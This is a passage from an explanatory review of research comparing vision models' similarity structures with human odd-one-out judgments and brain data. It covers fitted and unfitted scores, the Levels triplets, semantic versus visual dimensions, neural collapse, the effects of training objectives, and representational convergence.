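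Part of the explanation is that fitting makes models more alike. The correlation between two models' distance tables was typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards, since all the models had moved towards the same human choices. The size of this change, measured as one minus the correlation between a model's tables before and after fitting, was 0.17 for CLIP and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Models that changed a lot were harder to recover because their synthetic answers reflected the fitted structure more than the original one. A model that had started closer to that fitted structure could often learn it better from limited data.

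Models with high effective dimensionality after fitting were also harder to recover. This measure estimates how many directions in the space carry a substantial part of the variation between images. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. For example, four directions with equal variance give a value of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06.

Avitan and Golan then repeated the simulations with less flexible fits and with no fitting at all. As they reduced the flexibility, they identified the source more reliably, but the models predicted real human choices less well. An analyst who looks only at predictive accuracy will therefore choose the most flexible fit, even though it makes the models hardest to tell apart.

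These percentages depend on the 20 models chosen, and a set with fewer close competitors would be easier to tell apart. The study also covers only one task. A success rate near 80 percent is still far above the 5 percent expected by chance, so fitted scores can separate a poor candidate from a good one. They are much less reliable for choosing between close candidates, such as CLIP at 59.6 percent and ViT-L/16 at 59.3. For that, Avitan and Golan recommend using images on which the candidates disagree, which may help more than adding random triplets, and fitting with tighter constraints, such as a ban on negative values.

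### Features that people may not have

Researchers usually predict people's responses from a model's features, and not the reverse. This hides features that the model represents but people don't. Suppose a brain responds to whether an object is an animal and whether it is green, while a model represents both of these as well as the photograph's sharpness and the background's texture. A researcher could predict the brain's responses perfectly by giving the two extra features a weight of zero, even though half of what the model represents has no counterpart in the brain.

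Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto looked for such features in a study published as *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026). Earlier studies had mostly tested how well a model's representations predict the activity of neurons. Muzellec and Kar also tested how well the neurons predict the model's units, the individual numbers in its representations. According to York University's summary, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

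The models predicted neural activity fairly well, but many of the models' features could not be predicted as well from that activity. This gap did not appear when the researchers predicted one brain's neurons from another's, which is evidence against the explanation that they had simply recorded too few neurons. The parts of a model that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. This links the result to how people report organising objects, although the study mainly compared models with neural activity.

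The comparison between brains shows that the recordings contain enough information to predict similar recordings from another animal. But a model feature could still exist in the brain, either in neurons that nobody recorded or in a form that a linear prediction misses. Kar cautiously writes that the models partly use internal strategies that the brain "may not use".

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tested whether training could narrow the gap. They used a self-supervised network, a type in which Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large asymmetry. The neural data were responses to 3,200 images from 168 recording sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They predicted each site's responses from the network's units, and each unit's responses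 from the sites, and tested both kinds of prediction on images they had held back.

Kostousov and colleagues changed the training so that more of the variation between images fell along a few directions. With the strongest version of this change, the share of variance in the network's units that the neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 percent, but the share that the network could predict in the neurons fell. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares, rose from about 20 to 31 percent. This implies that the network's prediction of the neurons dropped from roughly 60 percent to roughly 33, which seems too large a loss to call modest, as they do.

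The result also shows one way to improve the reverse score without making a network more brain-like. A network whose units vary in fewer independent ways is easier to predict, so the gain may come partly from removing detail, including detail that had helped to predict the neurons.

Fitting a model to the THINGS choices can also hide its surplus features. The matrix W can give very low weight to any feature that doesn't help predict human answers, so surplus features hardly lower a fitted score. They do affect an unfitted score, because every feature contributes to the distances between images.

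### Strong features and useful features

Apart from surplus features, a similarity table can be distorted because it mostly reflects whatever varies most in a representation, which may be a poor guide to what the model computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that outputs two properties of each input. One is simple enough to compute with a weighted sum of the input numbers, while the other requires a complex, non-linear calculation. The network learned both well enough to make no errors on new inputs.

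The network computes each property from the layer just before the output with one linear step, so the two have the same role in that layer. But the simple property accounted for more than 50 percent of the layer's variance, and the complex one for only about 5 percent.

Suppose the simple property moves a point to +3 or −3 along one axis, and the complex property moves it to +1 or −1 along another. A readout can recover both properties perfectly by checking the sign on each axis. But two inputs that differ only in the simple property have a squared distance of 36, compared with 4 for two that differ only in the complex one. The table of distances would therefore make the network appear to represent mainly the simple property.

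RSA then gives misleading results. A network that computes both the simple and the complex property appears very similar to one that computes only the simple property, and very different from one that computes only the complex property. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks computed whether sums of their inputs were odd or even. According to RSA, they were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only simple properties.

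Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons why simple properties take up more of a network's representation than complex ones. First, networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the representation. When the researchers trained a network on the complex property first, the gap narrowed. Second, there are several ways to compute a complex property, and these can produce different similarity structures. The effect occurs in convolutional networks and transformers as well as in these small networks. Properties that are more common in the training data also take up more of the representation.

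Comparisons with people can therefore mislead in two ways. A model and a person could have similar tables because both strongly represent a few simple or common properties, but differ in subtler ones. Or a model could compute the properties that people care about and still have an unhumanlike table, because colour or texture varies more in its representations. Changing the measure doesn't readily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure could ignore how much each direction varies, but many of the weakly varying directions are noise.

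They also caution against giving up on such comparisons, because the strongly represented properties do influence what the network does, and two networks with similar representations usually share some of their computations. There is some evidence that full-sized models share more than superficial properties. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* covers 162 models and finds that the dimensions they share capture high-level, conceptual properties of objects. Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex better (r = 0.74). However, the shared concepts could simply be the ones that are easiest to learn from photographs.

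### Reading a score

Which score matters depends on how someone intends to use the model. SimCLR-L agreed with people on 38.8 percent of triplets before fitting, only about five points above guessing, and on 56.9 percent afterwards. The lower figure is the relevant one for a photo-search program that returns the nearest images, because it would use the model's distances as they are. Its users should expect results that often seem odd to them. The higher figure is more encouraging for a developer who plans to train a new readout on top of the model, because much of the information behind people's choices is present in a usable form.

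A low score before fitting is good evidence that a model organises the tested images differently from people, but weak evidence that it lacks the relevant concepts. A low score after a linear fit to human data is stronger evidence that the concepts are missing, provided there were enough data for the fit. Even then, the model may represent the information in a form that no linear transformation can extract.

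A high unfitted score is unlikely to be an accident, because nothing in the model has been adjusted to the human data. It is evidence that the two similarity structures broadly match for the tested images, but not for other kinds of images. A high score can also hide a consistent error about a few items, as with the lizard. To find such errors, researchers have to look at individual triplets or compare the particular mistakes that models and people make.

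A high score after fitting supports only the claim that people's choices can be predicted from what the model represents. The score alone does not show that the model reaches its answers the way people do, or that it is closer to people than another model with nearly the same score.

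## Where models' organisation departs from people's

An overall agreement score averages over very different kinds of comparison. The Levels dataset has separate triplets for broad groupings, differences within a category and category boundaries. Muttenthaler and colleagues used it to test eight models before any retraining. Each score below is the share of triplets on which the model picks the same odd one out as the majority of five people.

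| Model | Training | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| ViT-S | Image labels | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| ViT-B | Image labels | 36.09% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| ViT-L | Image labels | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| CapPa | Images with text | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B) | Images with text | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
| SigLIP (So400m) | Images with text | 50.24% | 57.27% | 90.42% |
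| DINOv1 | Images only | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| Agreement among people | | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

S, B and L stand for small, base and large versions of the same architecture. The large classifier has the best score in the table on category boundaries and the worst on the other two types. The ranges in the study's main text start with ViT-B, at 36.09 percent for coarse triplets and 46.04 percent for fine ones, but its supplement lists the lower ViT-L scores shown in the table.

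### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The answer to a triplet depends only on which pair is closest, so a model gets a class-boundary triplet right if it places images of the same category close together. In a coarse triplet, all three images are far apart, so the answer depends on small differences between large distances.

Suppose a classifier gives two photographs of lizards a cosine similarity of 0.80, a lizard and a lime 0.12, a lizard and a dog 0.08, and a dog and a lime 0.05. With two lizards and a dog, the lizards are the closest pair and the dog is the odd one out, as people would say. This would be true for any similarity between lizard and dog below 0.80. With a lizard, a dog and a lime, the lizard and lime are the closest pair by only 0.04, which makes the dog the odd one out, whereas people would choose the lime. A model can therefore match people on every category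 boundary while the order of its similarities between different categories is close to random.

Some classifiers do not fit this description. The supplement also covers four older convolutional networks that learned from ImageNet labels. AlexNet matched people on 49.81 percent of class-boundary triplets and VGG-16 on 64.58 percent, while ResNet-50 reached 91.90 percent. ResNet-50 also scored 46.46 percent on coarse triplets, ten points above ViT-B. On THINGS, where most triplets are coarse, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured 34.84 percent for their ViT-L, but Avitan and Golan measured 53.7 percent for another ViT-L that had learned from image labels. Learning from labels therefore leads to near-chance scores on broad groupings in some networks but not all.

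### Differences within a category

The fine-grained scores only partly support Muttenthaler and colleagues' view that models capture local relations well and global ones poorly. ViT-B scores about 13 points above guessing on fine triplets and 3 points above it on coarse ones, but even its fine-triplet score is 20 points below the agreement among people.

All three photographs in a fine triplet come from a single ImageNet category, so a triplet might show three dogs of the same breed in different poses and settings. The fine triplets therefore don't test whether a poodle is judged closer to a terrier than to a husky.

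Peterson and colleagues' earlier similarity ratings come closer to that question, because some of their image sets contain only one broad category, such as animals, furniture or fruit. ViT-B's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.234 within such categories and was 0.092 for pictures of assorted objects. Five of the seven models tested matched people better within categories. The exceptions were DINOv2 (0.462 within categories, 0.479 for assorted objects) and SigLIP (0.329 and 0.386). Small differences between the two correlations mean little, because the sets contain different pictures and people may rate some sets more consistently than others. The weakness at broad groupings is clearest in the supervised classifiers.

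### How much of the gap is human disagreement?

People agree with one another on only 62 percent of coarse answers, so some mismatch with a model is unavoidable. But every model was tested on the same triplets, so this disagreement cannot explain why DINOv2 matched people 21 percentage points more often than ViT-B did. The triplets contain a consistent human pattern that ViT-B mostly fails to reproduce. Levels has roughly 29,600 triplets in all, so ViT-B's tiny margin above chance is probably real.

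DINOv2 scores close to people on coarse triplets, at 57.38 percent against their 61.92 percent. This comparison understates the gap, because the model only has to match the majority answer. All seven models retrained on human-like judgments scored between 65.70 and 68.60 percent on the same triplets. DINOv2 is 11 points below the highest of these scores, so its real shortfall is at least that large.

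No model in the study, retrained or not, did better on fine triplets than DINOv1, whose 62.92 percent is three points below the human figure. That gap could come entirely from ambiguous triplets, as could the half-point gap between ViT-B and people on class-boundary triplets, where five other models score slightly above the human figure. Ambiguity cannot fully explain CapPa's 70.37 percent on the same triplets, which is 19 points below the human figure. People agree most on class-boundary triplets, so CapPa often separates two images that nearly everyone puts together.

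### Uncertainty at the wrong places

A model can also differ from people in which choices are hard for it. Muttenthaler and colleagues turned the three similarities in each triplet into probabilities and measured the model's uncertainty as their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.11, and three equal probabilities give the maximum, about 1.10. The researchers then correlated each triplet's entropy with the time people took to answer it.

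| Triplet type | Correlation with human response time, across models |
|---|---|
| Coarse | −0.014 to 0.184 |
| Fine | 0.047 to 0.160 |
| Class-boundary | 0.208 to 0.432 |

Response time is a noisy measure, so even a perfect model of human uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with it. Disagreement among people is a fairer benchmark, and its correlation with response time is 0.325 for coarse triplets. The best unmodified model reaches a little over half that figure, and the worst shows no correlation. At category boundaries, the correlation for human disagreement is 0.443, and the best model nearly matches it.

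A photo-sorting program might pass the cases it is uncertain about to a person for checking. For broad groupings, those cases would be nearly unrelated to the ones people find difficult, and the program could sort an ambiguous picture with high confidence.

### Lizards beside fruit

ViT-B places lizards near plants and fruits, which illustrates what a low coarse score can mean for individual images. A green lizard on a branch can share texture, colour and background with a lime on a tree, but no single visual feature shows that lizards, dogs and fish are all animals.

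Vision models can also fail to separate broad categories. Lampinen and Greff show a map of a classifier's representations in which animals, food and furniture mix together, with a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass close to one another. They also mention that a system able to identify hundreds of car models may still fail to represent that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

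These maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to the two along which the images vary most, so categories that overlap on the page may be separate in the full space. The low coarse scores are better evidence, because they come from the full representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a second kind of map, designed to preserve both near and far relations, to 85,000 ImageNet images, and the ViT-B classifier's representations formed many tiny clusters. One would expect this from a model that does well at category boundaries and badly at broad groupings, because it keeps similar images together but scatters the groups.

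The models also differ from one another, so no single arrangement sets them all apart from people. Before retraining, networks trained in different ways had quite different similarity structures, especially the supervised classifiers.

### A network as a participant

A map can suggest that texture or colour placed the lizards near the fruit, but it can't show how much such properties matter across all images. Mahner and colleagues measured this by giving a network the same odd-one-out task that people did in the original experiment.

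The researchers used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Neuroscientists often use it as a model of human vision, although its scores on Levels are modest (40.18 percent coarse, 49.95 fine and 64.58 class-boundary). The researchers showed it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and used its representations to compute its choices for 20 million random triplets. They then applied VICE, which infers dimensions from choices, separately to the network's choices and to the 4.7 million human choices.

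VICE started with 150 possible dimensions for both the network and people, then removed those relevant to almost no objects, leaving 70 for the network and 68 for people. These dimensions accounted for 84.03 percent of the variance in similarity between images for the network and 82.85 percent for people, so the two sets are about equally complete. These similar figures don't show whether the dimensions have the same content.

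To find out what the dimensions contained, the researchers had people look at the images with high values on each one. Twelve volunteers described the network's dimensions in their own words. Their descriptions covered what the objects were (food, technology), how they looked (round, green, stringy), or both (green and organic). Two raters then classified every dimension as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 81.86 percent of these decisions, and a third rater settled the rest.

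Semantic dimensions dominated the human set, which had only a few mixed ones. The network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Six of the network's dimensions and five of the human ones were unclear, but in a separate rating, the network's dimensions were judged less coherent overall.

Even blind ratings can be biased when members of the researchers' own laboratory make them, and VGG-16 is only one network. Mahner and colleagues therefore ran an independent check using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and also collected ratings of four other networks. Both showed a similar visual bias. Within VGG-16, the bias was stronger in the earlier, convolutional layers than in the last layer before the output.

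It is well established that semantic properties dominate people's considered similarity judgments, but they may not dominate everything that human vision does. Participants in the odd-one-out task had time to think about what the objects were. Mahner and colleagues note that people may rely mainly on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance, and Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues found that tasks based on response speed capture mostly visual features.

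### Dimensions that only look alike

Many of the network's dimensions seemed to have a human counterpart, such as an animal dimension or a string dimension. Before comparing the dimensions, the researchers tested whether the labels accurately described the network's dimensions. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts a dimension's value from the network's representation of any image. It explained more than 75 percent of the variance for every dimension and more than 85 percent for most, so they could also score new images.

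They then ran three tests:

- A method called Grad-CAM marked the parts of a photograph that most influenced a given dimension. The marked regions generally fitted the dimension's label.
- An image generator produced 100,000 pictures. The researchers took those with the highest predicted value on a dimension and adjusted them to raise it further. The results showed the property that the label named.
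- The researchers altered an object's colour, shape or background and checked whether the matching dimension rose or fell. It largely did.

All three tests suggested that the network had coherent properties much like people's, but the direct comparison found only a partial match. Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The best pairs reached a correlation of 0.80, but the values declined steadily after the first few. The full similarity tables correlated at 0.55, so they share about 30 percent of their variance. Noise in the human data can't account for a gap that large, since the human dimensions captured 91.20 percent of the explainable variance. The partial match was spread across many dimensions, and it took 40 of the network's to account for 95 percent of it.

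The researchers looked for images with a high value on one dimension of a pair and a low value on the other, to see where the two differed. Animals consistently had high values on the human version of the animal dimension, but some had very low values on the network's version. The network's version also gave high values to things that are not animals, such as cages, mesh and natural objects. Similarly, the network's string dimension gave high values to objects that are not string-like. It may respond to thin, curved shapes in general.

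The three tests missed this because they mostly examined images on which the dimension was strong. If the twenty highest-scoring images all show animals, "animal" looks like the right name, and an image generated to score higher will probably show an animal too. The errors are further down the list, among the animals that score low and the cages that score high. A label's fit to the highest-scoring images is therefore weak evidence that the dimension stands for that concept.

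### The same choice for different reasons

These differences do not necessarily change the answer to a triplet. Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions mattered for individual choices by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the predicted probability of the choice changed.

In an invented example, the images are a lettuce, a lime and a boot, and the boot shares no property with the other two. For people, "food" adds 2.0 to the similarity of lettuce and lime, and "green" adds 0.4. For the network, the two values are swapped.

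| Dimensions kept | People reject the boot | Network rejects the boot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 85% |
| "Food" removed | 43% | 79% |
| "Green" removed | 79% | 43% |

Given lettuce, a lime and a boot, people and the network both pair the lettuce with the lime, and with the same confidence. People do so mainly because both are food, and the network mainly because both are green. When a red apple replaces the boot, people pair lettuce with lime only 43 percent of the time, because the apple is as similar to each of them as food as they are to each other. The network still pairs them 79 percent of the time.

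Mahner and colleagues identified the most important dimension in each of 10 million real triplets, for people and for the network. It was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for the network. This difference was larger than the difference in the number of dimensions of each type, so people's semantic dimensions also carry extra weight in their decisions. In a sizable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice even though their representations differed strongly.

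Agreement on a set of triplets can therefore overstate how similar two systems are. This is likely with everyday photographs, because objects of the same kind often look alike, so judging by appearance or by kind leads to the same pair. The two systems diverge on images where appearance and kind conflict, like the lizard and the lime.

### Which concepts, and in which models

Models capture some human concepts better than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. People connect a crown with a throne, or a racket with a swimming cap, because they know how these objects are used, even though the objects look little alike.

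The good result for animals is consistent with the misplaced lizards, because a network can contain the information that a lizard is an animal without that information having much effect on the distances between its representations.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026), the largest comparison so far, supports this reading. It broke the similarity table of each of its 162 models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Online participants then labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions. Of those that recurred most, 80 percent were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. Only 4 percent had no recognisable content, compared with 78 percent of those that recurred least. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same however consistently they recurred.

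These results qualify the finding of a visual bias, because "texture and colour" only partly describes what sets models apart from people. The part of a model's organisation that it shares with other models is largely conceptual, and much of the rest has no content that people can name.

However, how often a dimension recurred in other models had almost no relation to how much it contributed to its own model's similarity table (a correlation of 0.08). Predictions of human odd-one-out choices were right 42 percent of the time using only the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. Even the shared half was far below the ceiling of about 67 percent on THINGS. Splitting a model into 50 dimensions and then using half of them discards information, which lowers both scores. Even so, the concepts that vision models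 share are only a small part of what people use to decide which things belong together.

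## How training shapes a model's organisation

Most training rewards a vision model for correct outputs, not for sensible distances between images. A classifier learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for one image is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct category. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 goes to "wolf", the loss is 0.51. If it goes to "truck", the loss is also 0.51. People would find the second mistake much stranger, but the loss treats both as equally wrong. It therefore gives the model no direct reason to place dogs nearer to wolves than to trucks.

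Dogs and wolves look alike, so a network tends to give them similar representations until it has learned to tell them apart. Training then works against this similarity by lowering the score of each wrong category in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If a dog photograph gets 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.003 for "truck", training pushes the wolf score down a hundred times as hard. It therefore pushes hardest to separate categories that people would keep close together.

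### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse, which they found by training classifiers well past the point where the classifiers stopped making errors on the training images. The representations of images in each category moved towards their average, and the averages of the different categories moved towards equal distances from one another.

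An invented example with three categories shows why equal distances lower the loss. Suppose every representation lies on a circle of radius 1, and each category's readout weights have length 3 and point in the same direction as the representations of its images.

| Arrangement | Dog | Wolf | Truck | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs near wolves | 0° | 40° | 200° | 0.27 |
| Equal distances | 0° | 120° | 240° | 0.02 |

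In the first arrangement, a dog photograph gets scores of 3 for "dog", 2.30 for "wolf" and −2.82 for "truck", so the probability of "dog" is only 0.67. In the second, the scores are 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and the probability rises to 0.98. The probability of the correct label falls slightly for truck photographs but rises far more for dogs and wolves. Every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5 in the second arrangement, so a triplet of a dog, a wolf and a truck has no odd one out.

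With K categories, the cosine between any two category averages approaches −1/(K − 1). For 1,000 categories, the cosine is about −0.001, so the averages are almost at right angles to each other. A fully collapsed network could label every image correctly even if its representations contained no information about which categories are related.

On the Levels dataset, a fully collapsed network would pick the image from the other category in every class-boundary triplet and guess on the rest. The ViT-L classifier comes fairly close, since it did best of the eight unmodified models at category boundaries and worst on the other two types of triplet. ResNet-50, which scored 11 points higher on coarse triplets, is further from collapse. These scores are indirect evidence, since a proper test would compare the spread within each category with the distances between category averages. Collapse is likely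 to stay incomplete in practice. Training for many networks stops before they label every training image correctly. In addition, K averages can be equally far apart only in a space of at least K − 1 dimensions, so a ViT-B, with 768 dimensions, has too few for 1,000 categories.

In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the category scores retain some of the missing relations. In classifiers trained with the usual loss, these scores matched people's odd-one-out choices better than the preceding layer did. This is probably because a dog photograph still gets a higher score for "wolf" than for "truck", even when both probabilities are tiny.

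### Training without category labels

A contrastive self-supervised model such as SimCLR has no categories to separate. Its loss for two altered copies of one photograph is

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σ exp(s⁻/T))]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the two copies, each s⁻ is the similarity to a copy of some other photograph, and T is a temperature. This is the classification loss again, with every photograph as its own category. A second dog counts as a wrong answer just as a truck does. The alterations are what favour a more sensible arrangement. To match two copies with different crops and colours, the network has to rely on what they still have in common, which often depends on the kind of object.

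The 2022 study compared several methods of this type. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which push different photographs apart, matched people more closely than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, which don't use negative examples. The order was reversed for ImageNet accuracy. Two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, did much worse than all of these. Jigsaw learns to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet learns to detect how far an image has been turned.

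Later results don't support a simple rule that negative examples help. DINOv1 and DINOv2 train without them, yet they had the best coarse scores of the eight unmodified models on Levels. DINOv1, which learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels, scored 16 points higher than the ViT-B classifier, as would be expected if training on the labels pushed related categories apart. But in Avitan and Golan's unfitted results on THINGS, a ViT-L classifier scored well above a DINOv2 model, so DINO's advantage over classifiers doesn't hold for every model and set of images.

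CLIP is trained with the contrastive loss, but each image is paired with a caption instead of a second copy of the image. Captions contain some information about how categories are related, because people write similar sentences about dogs and wolves. However, the loss still rewards the model for telling captions apart, and it treats a caption about a wolf as a wrong answer for a photograph of a dog, just as it does a caption about a truck.

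A captioning model such as CapPa learns to predict the words of an image's caption. The same information can help it predict "running" or "grass" for images of a dog and a horse, but its loss doesn't include the distance between the two images. CapPa uses a whole network, rather than a single linear step, to turn its representations into words, and that network can use information that hardly affects distances. This may be why CapPa did so much worse than the three classifiers on class-boundary triplets.

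Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude from the Levels results that standard objectives do not adequately capture how categories are nested. *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024) tested a modified contrastive objective, GenSim, in which two images count as similar if the same process probably generated them. Of the models compared, the GenSim model gave the highest probability to people's choices on all three types of Levels triplet. The researchers used each person's response time to set how confident the models' predictions should be, and tuned one number for every combination of person and model. Their results therefore can't be compared with the accuracy scores of other studies.

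### Objective, data and size

In the 2022 study, the researchers also tried to separate the effects of objective, architecture, size and data. They used existing models, so they looked for groups that differed in only one respect.

| Factor | Comparison | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | ResNet-50 networks trained with different losses | Substantial |
| Architecture | Different architectures trained with the same loss | Very small |
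| Size | Numbers of parameters within model families | No relation |
| Data | Image–text models and one trained on a vast private collection, compared with ImageNet models | Better with the larger, more varied data, most clearly after fitting |

After a linear fit, all the models with very large training sets agreed with people on 60 to 61.5 percent of triplets. The image–text models among them had learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data made little difference within that range. An embedding fitted directly to people's choices reached 64 percent. Muttenthaler and colleagues inferred that larger datasets alone were unlikely to close the gap.

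Training data also affected which concepts a model captured. Most networks captured sports-related objects poorly, but the models with the largest training sets did much better. ImageNet models were the worst at one of the animal dimensions. Image–text models were among the worst at vehicles before fitting, so varied data did not help with every concept.

The Levels results partly confirm the finding about size. Among the classifiers, larger models had lower coarse scores, but the larger of the two SigLIP models did slightly better than the smaller one. A larger model can be slightly more or slightly less like people, perhaps depending on its training objective.

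The finding about data needs more qualification, because data chosen to resemble everyday life did not help. Ecoset is a photograph dataset whose creators chose categories that matter to people, hoping that networks trained on it would resemble human vision more closely. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Ecoset models agreed with people less than ImageNet models of the same architecture did, and that a linear fit improved them less. In 2025, they found that Ecoset models had severe difficulty with the Levels triplets too. One possible reason is that choosing more natural categories doesn't change the loss, which still penalises calling a dog a truck no more than calling it a cat. That would explain why Ecoset fails to help, but not why it does worse than ImageNet.

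### Training on a handful of broad categories

If the problem is that the loss penalises all wrong labels equally, broader labels should help, because a label such as "animal" groups dogs with wolves but not with trucks. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by training networks on the same photographs with between 2 and 1,000 categories.

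To create the broad categories, they used the representations of an existing network:

1. They computed the network's representation of each of 1.26 million ImageNet images.
2. They found the directions along which these representations varied most, known as principal components.
3. They split the images at the median of the first direction, which gave two categories.
4. They added a split along the second direction to get four categories, along the third to get eight, and so on up to 64.

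Three splits give eight possible codes, one for each category. An image above the median on the first direction, below it on the second and above it on the third gets the code 101. When the codes came from CLIP, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and each category held between about 94,000 and 221,000 images.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels, changing only the labels between conditions. Most were small convolutional networks similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier. Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare each network with the 66-dimensional THINGS embedding of people's choices. They used 370 of the objects to choose the best layer and the other 1,484 to compute the score.

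A network trained on eight CLIP-derived categories matched people better than the same network trained on 1,000 categories. It also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP. The eight-category network outperformed the 1,000-category version on 82 percent of individual objects and, on average, in each of ten broad groups, such as living things and clothing. Labels from other sources gave similar results.

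| Source of the labels | Number of categories | Agreement with people, compared with 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, AlexNet or a supervised ViT | 2 to 64 | Higher throughout |
| DINOv3 | 2 to 64 | Clearly higher from 8 categories |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns | 2 to 57 | Higher from 10 categories |
| Three handmade distinctions | 8 | Higher, but lower than with 8 CLIP-derived categories |

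The handmade distinctions were between natural and manufactured, small and large, and indoor and outdoor. A language model generated initial labels for each ImageNet category, and the researchers corrected them.

Categories from DINOv3 also worked, even though it learned without labels or captions. This makes it less likely that the method depends on categories passing on human knowledge, as CLIP's might because it learned from captions that people wrote. The categories do have to be meaningful, though. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by their raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the resulting networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. With CLIP or AlexNet labels, training on as few as eight categories matched or exceeded 1,000-category training in comparisons with high-level visual areas, both in eight people and in two macaques.

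Even networks trained on the broad labels with only 10,000 photographs, about 1 percent of the training set, agreed with people more than a 1,000-category network trained on all of it. In ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B networks, broad labels also matched or exceeded the usual ones. When the researchers reduced both kinds of network to their leading principal components, the broad-label network matched people better when three or more were kept, which suggests it was not just a 1,000-category network with the detail removed.

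The evidence is firmer for the comparison with 1,000-category training than for the one with ready-made models. The ready-made models differ in data and training method, and Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the differences in results were statistically significant. They also trained each of the larger architectures only once per set of labels.

The choice of measure matters more, because RSA gives every pair of objects the same weight and most pairs of THINGS objects come from different broad groups. A network can therefore score well by keeping animals, food and vehicles apart, even if it arranges the animals quite differently from how people do. The object-by-object scores don't rule this out, because each one compares an object with all the others. The study did not use the Levels triplets, which would have shown whether the networks matched people better on broad groupings but worse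 on finer ones. Mehta and Bonner accept that eight categories cannot provide everything people need for fine-grained recognition, and suggest training on broad categories first and finer ones later.

### Do better models converge?

The difference from people may disappear as models become more capable, even without a change of labels. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models improve, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They expected this even between image models and text models, because the same world produces both photographs and sentences, so a good enough model of either should capture the same structure. If people's concepts also reflect that structure, models should become more like people.

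Huh and colleagues gave image models a set of pictures and language models the captions, and found that the two kinds of representation became more similar as the models improved. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the greater width and depth of larger models can inflate similarity scores. Wider models represent each input with more numbers, and when the test set is small, this can lead measures such as CKA to give a positive score even to unrelated data. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

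To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recomputed the score, including the search over layers. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one image model and one language model, using 1,024 pictures with text. The table shows how strongly the similarity between the models in each pair correlated with the language model's ability.

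| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole similarity table | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall arrangement of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

As models become more capable, they increasingly place the same items close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements converge. Even the distances between neighbouring items did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only in which items are neighbours.

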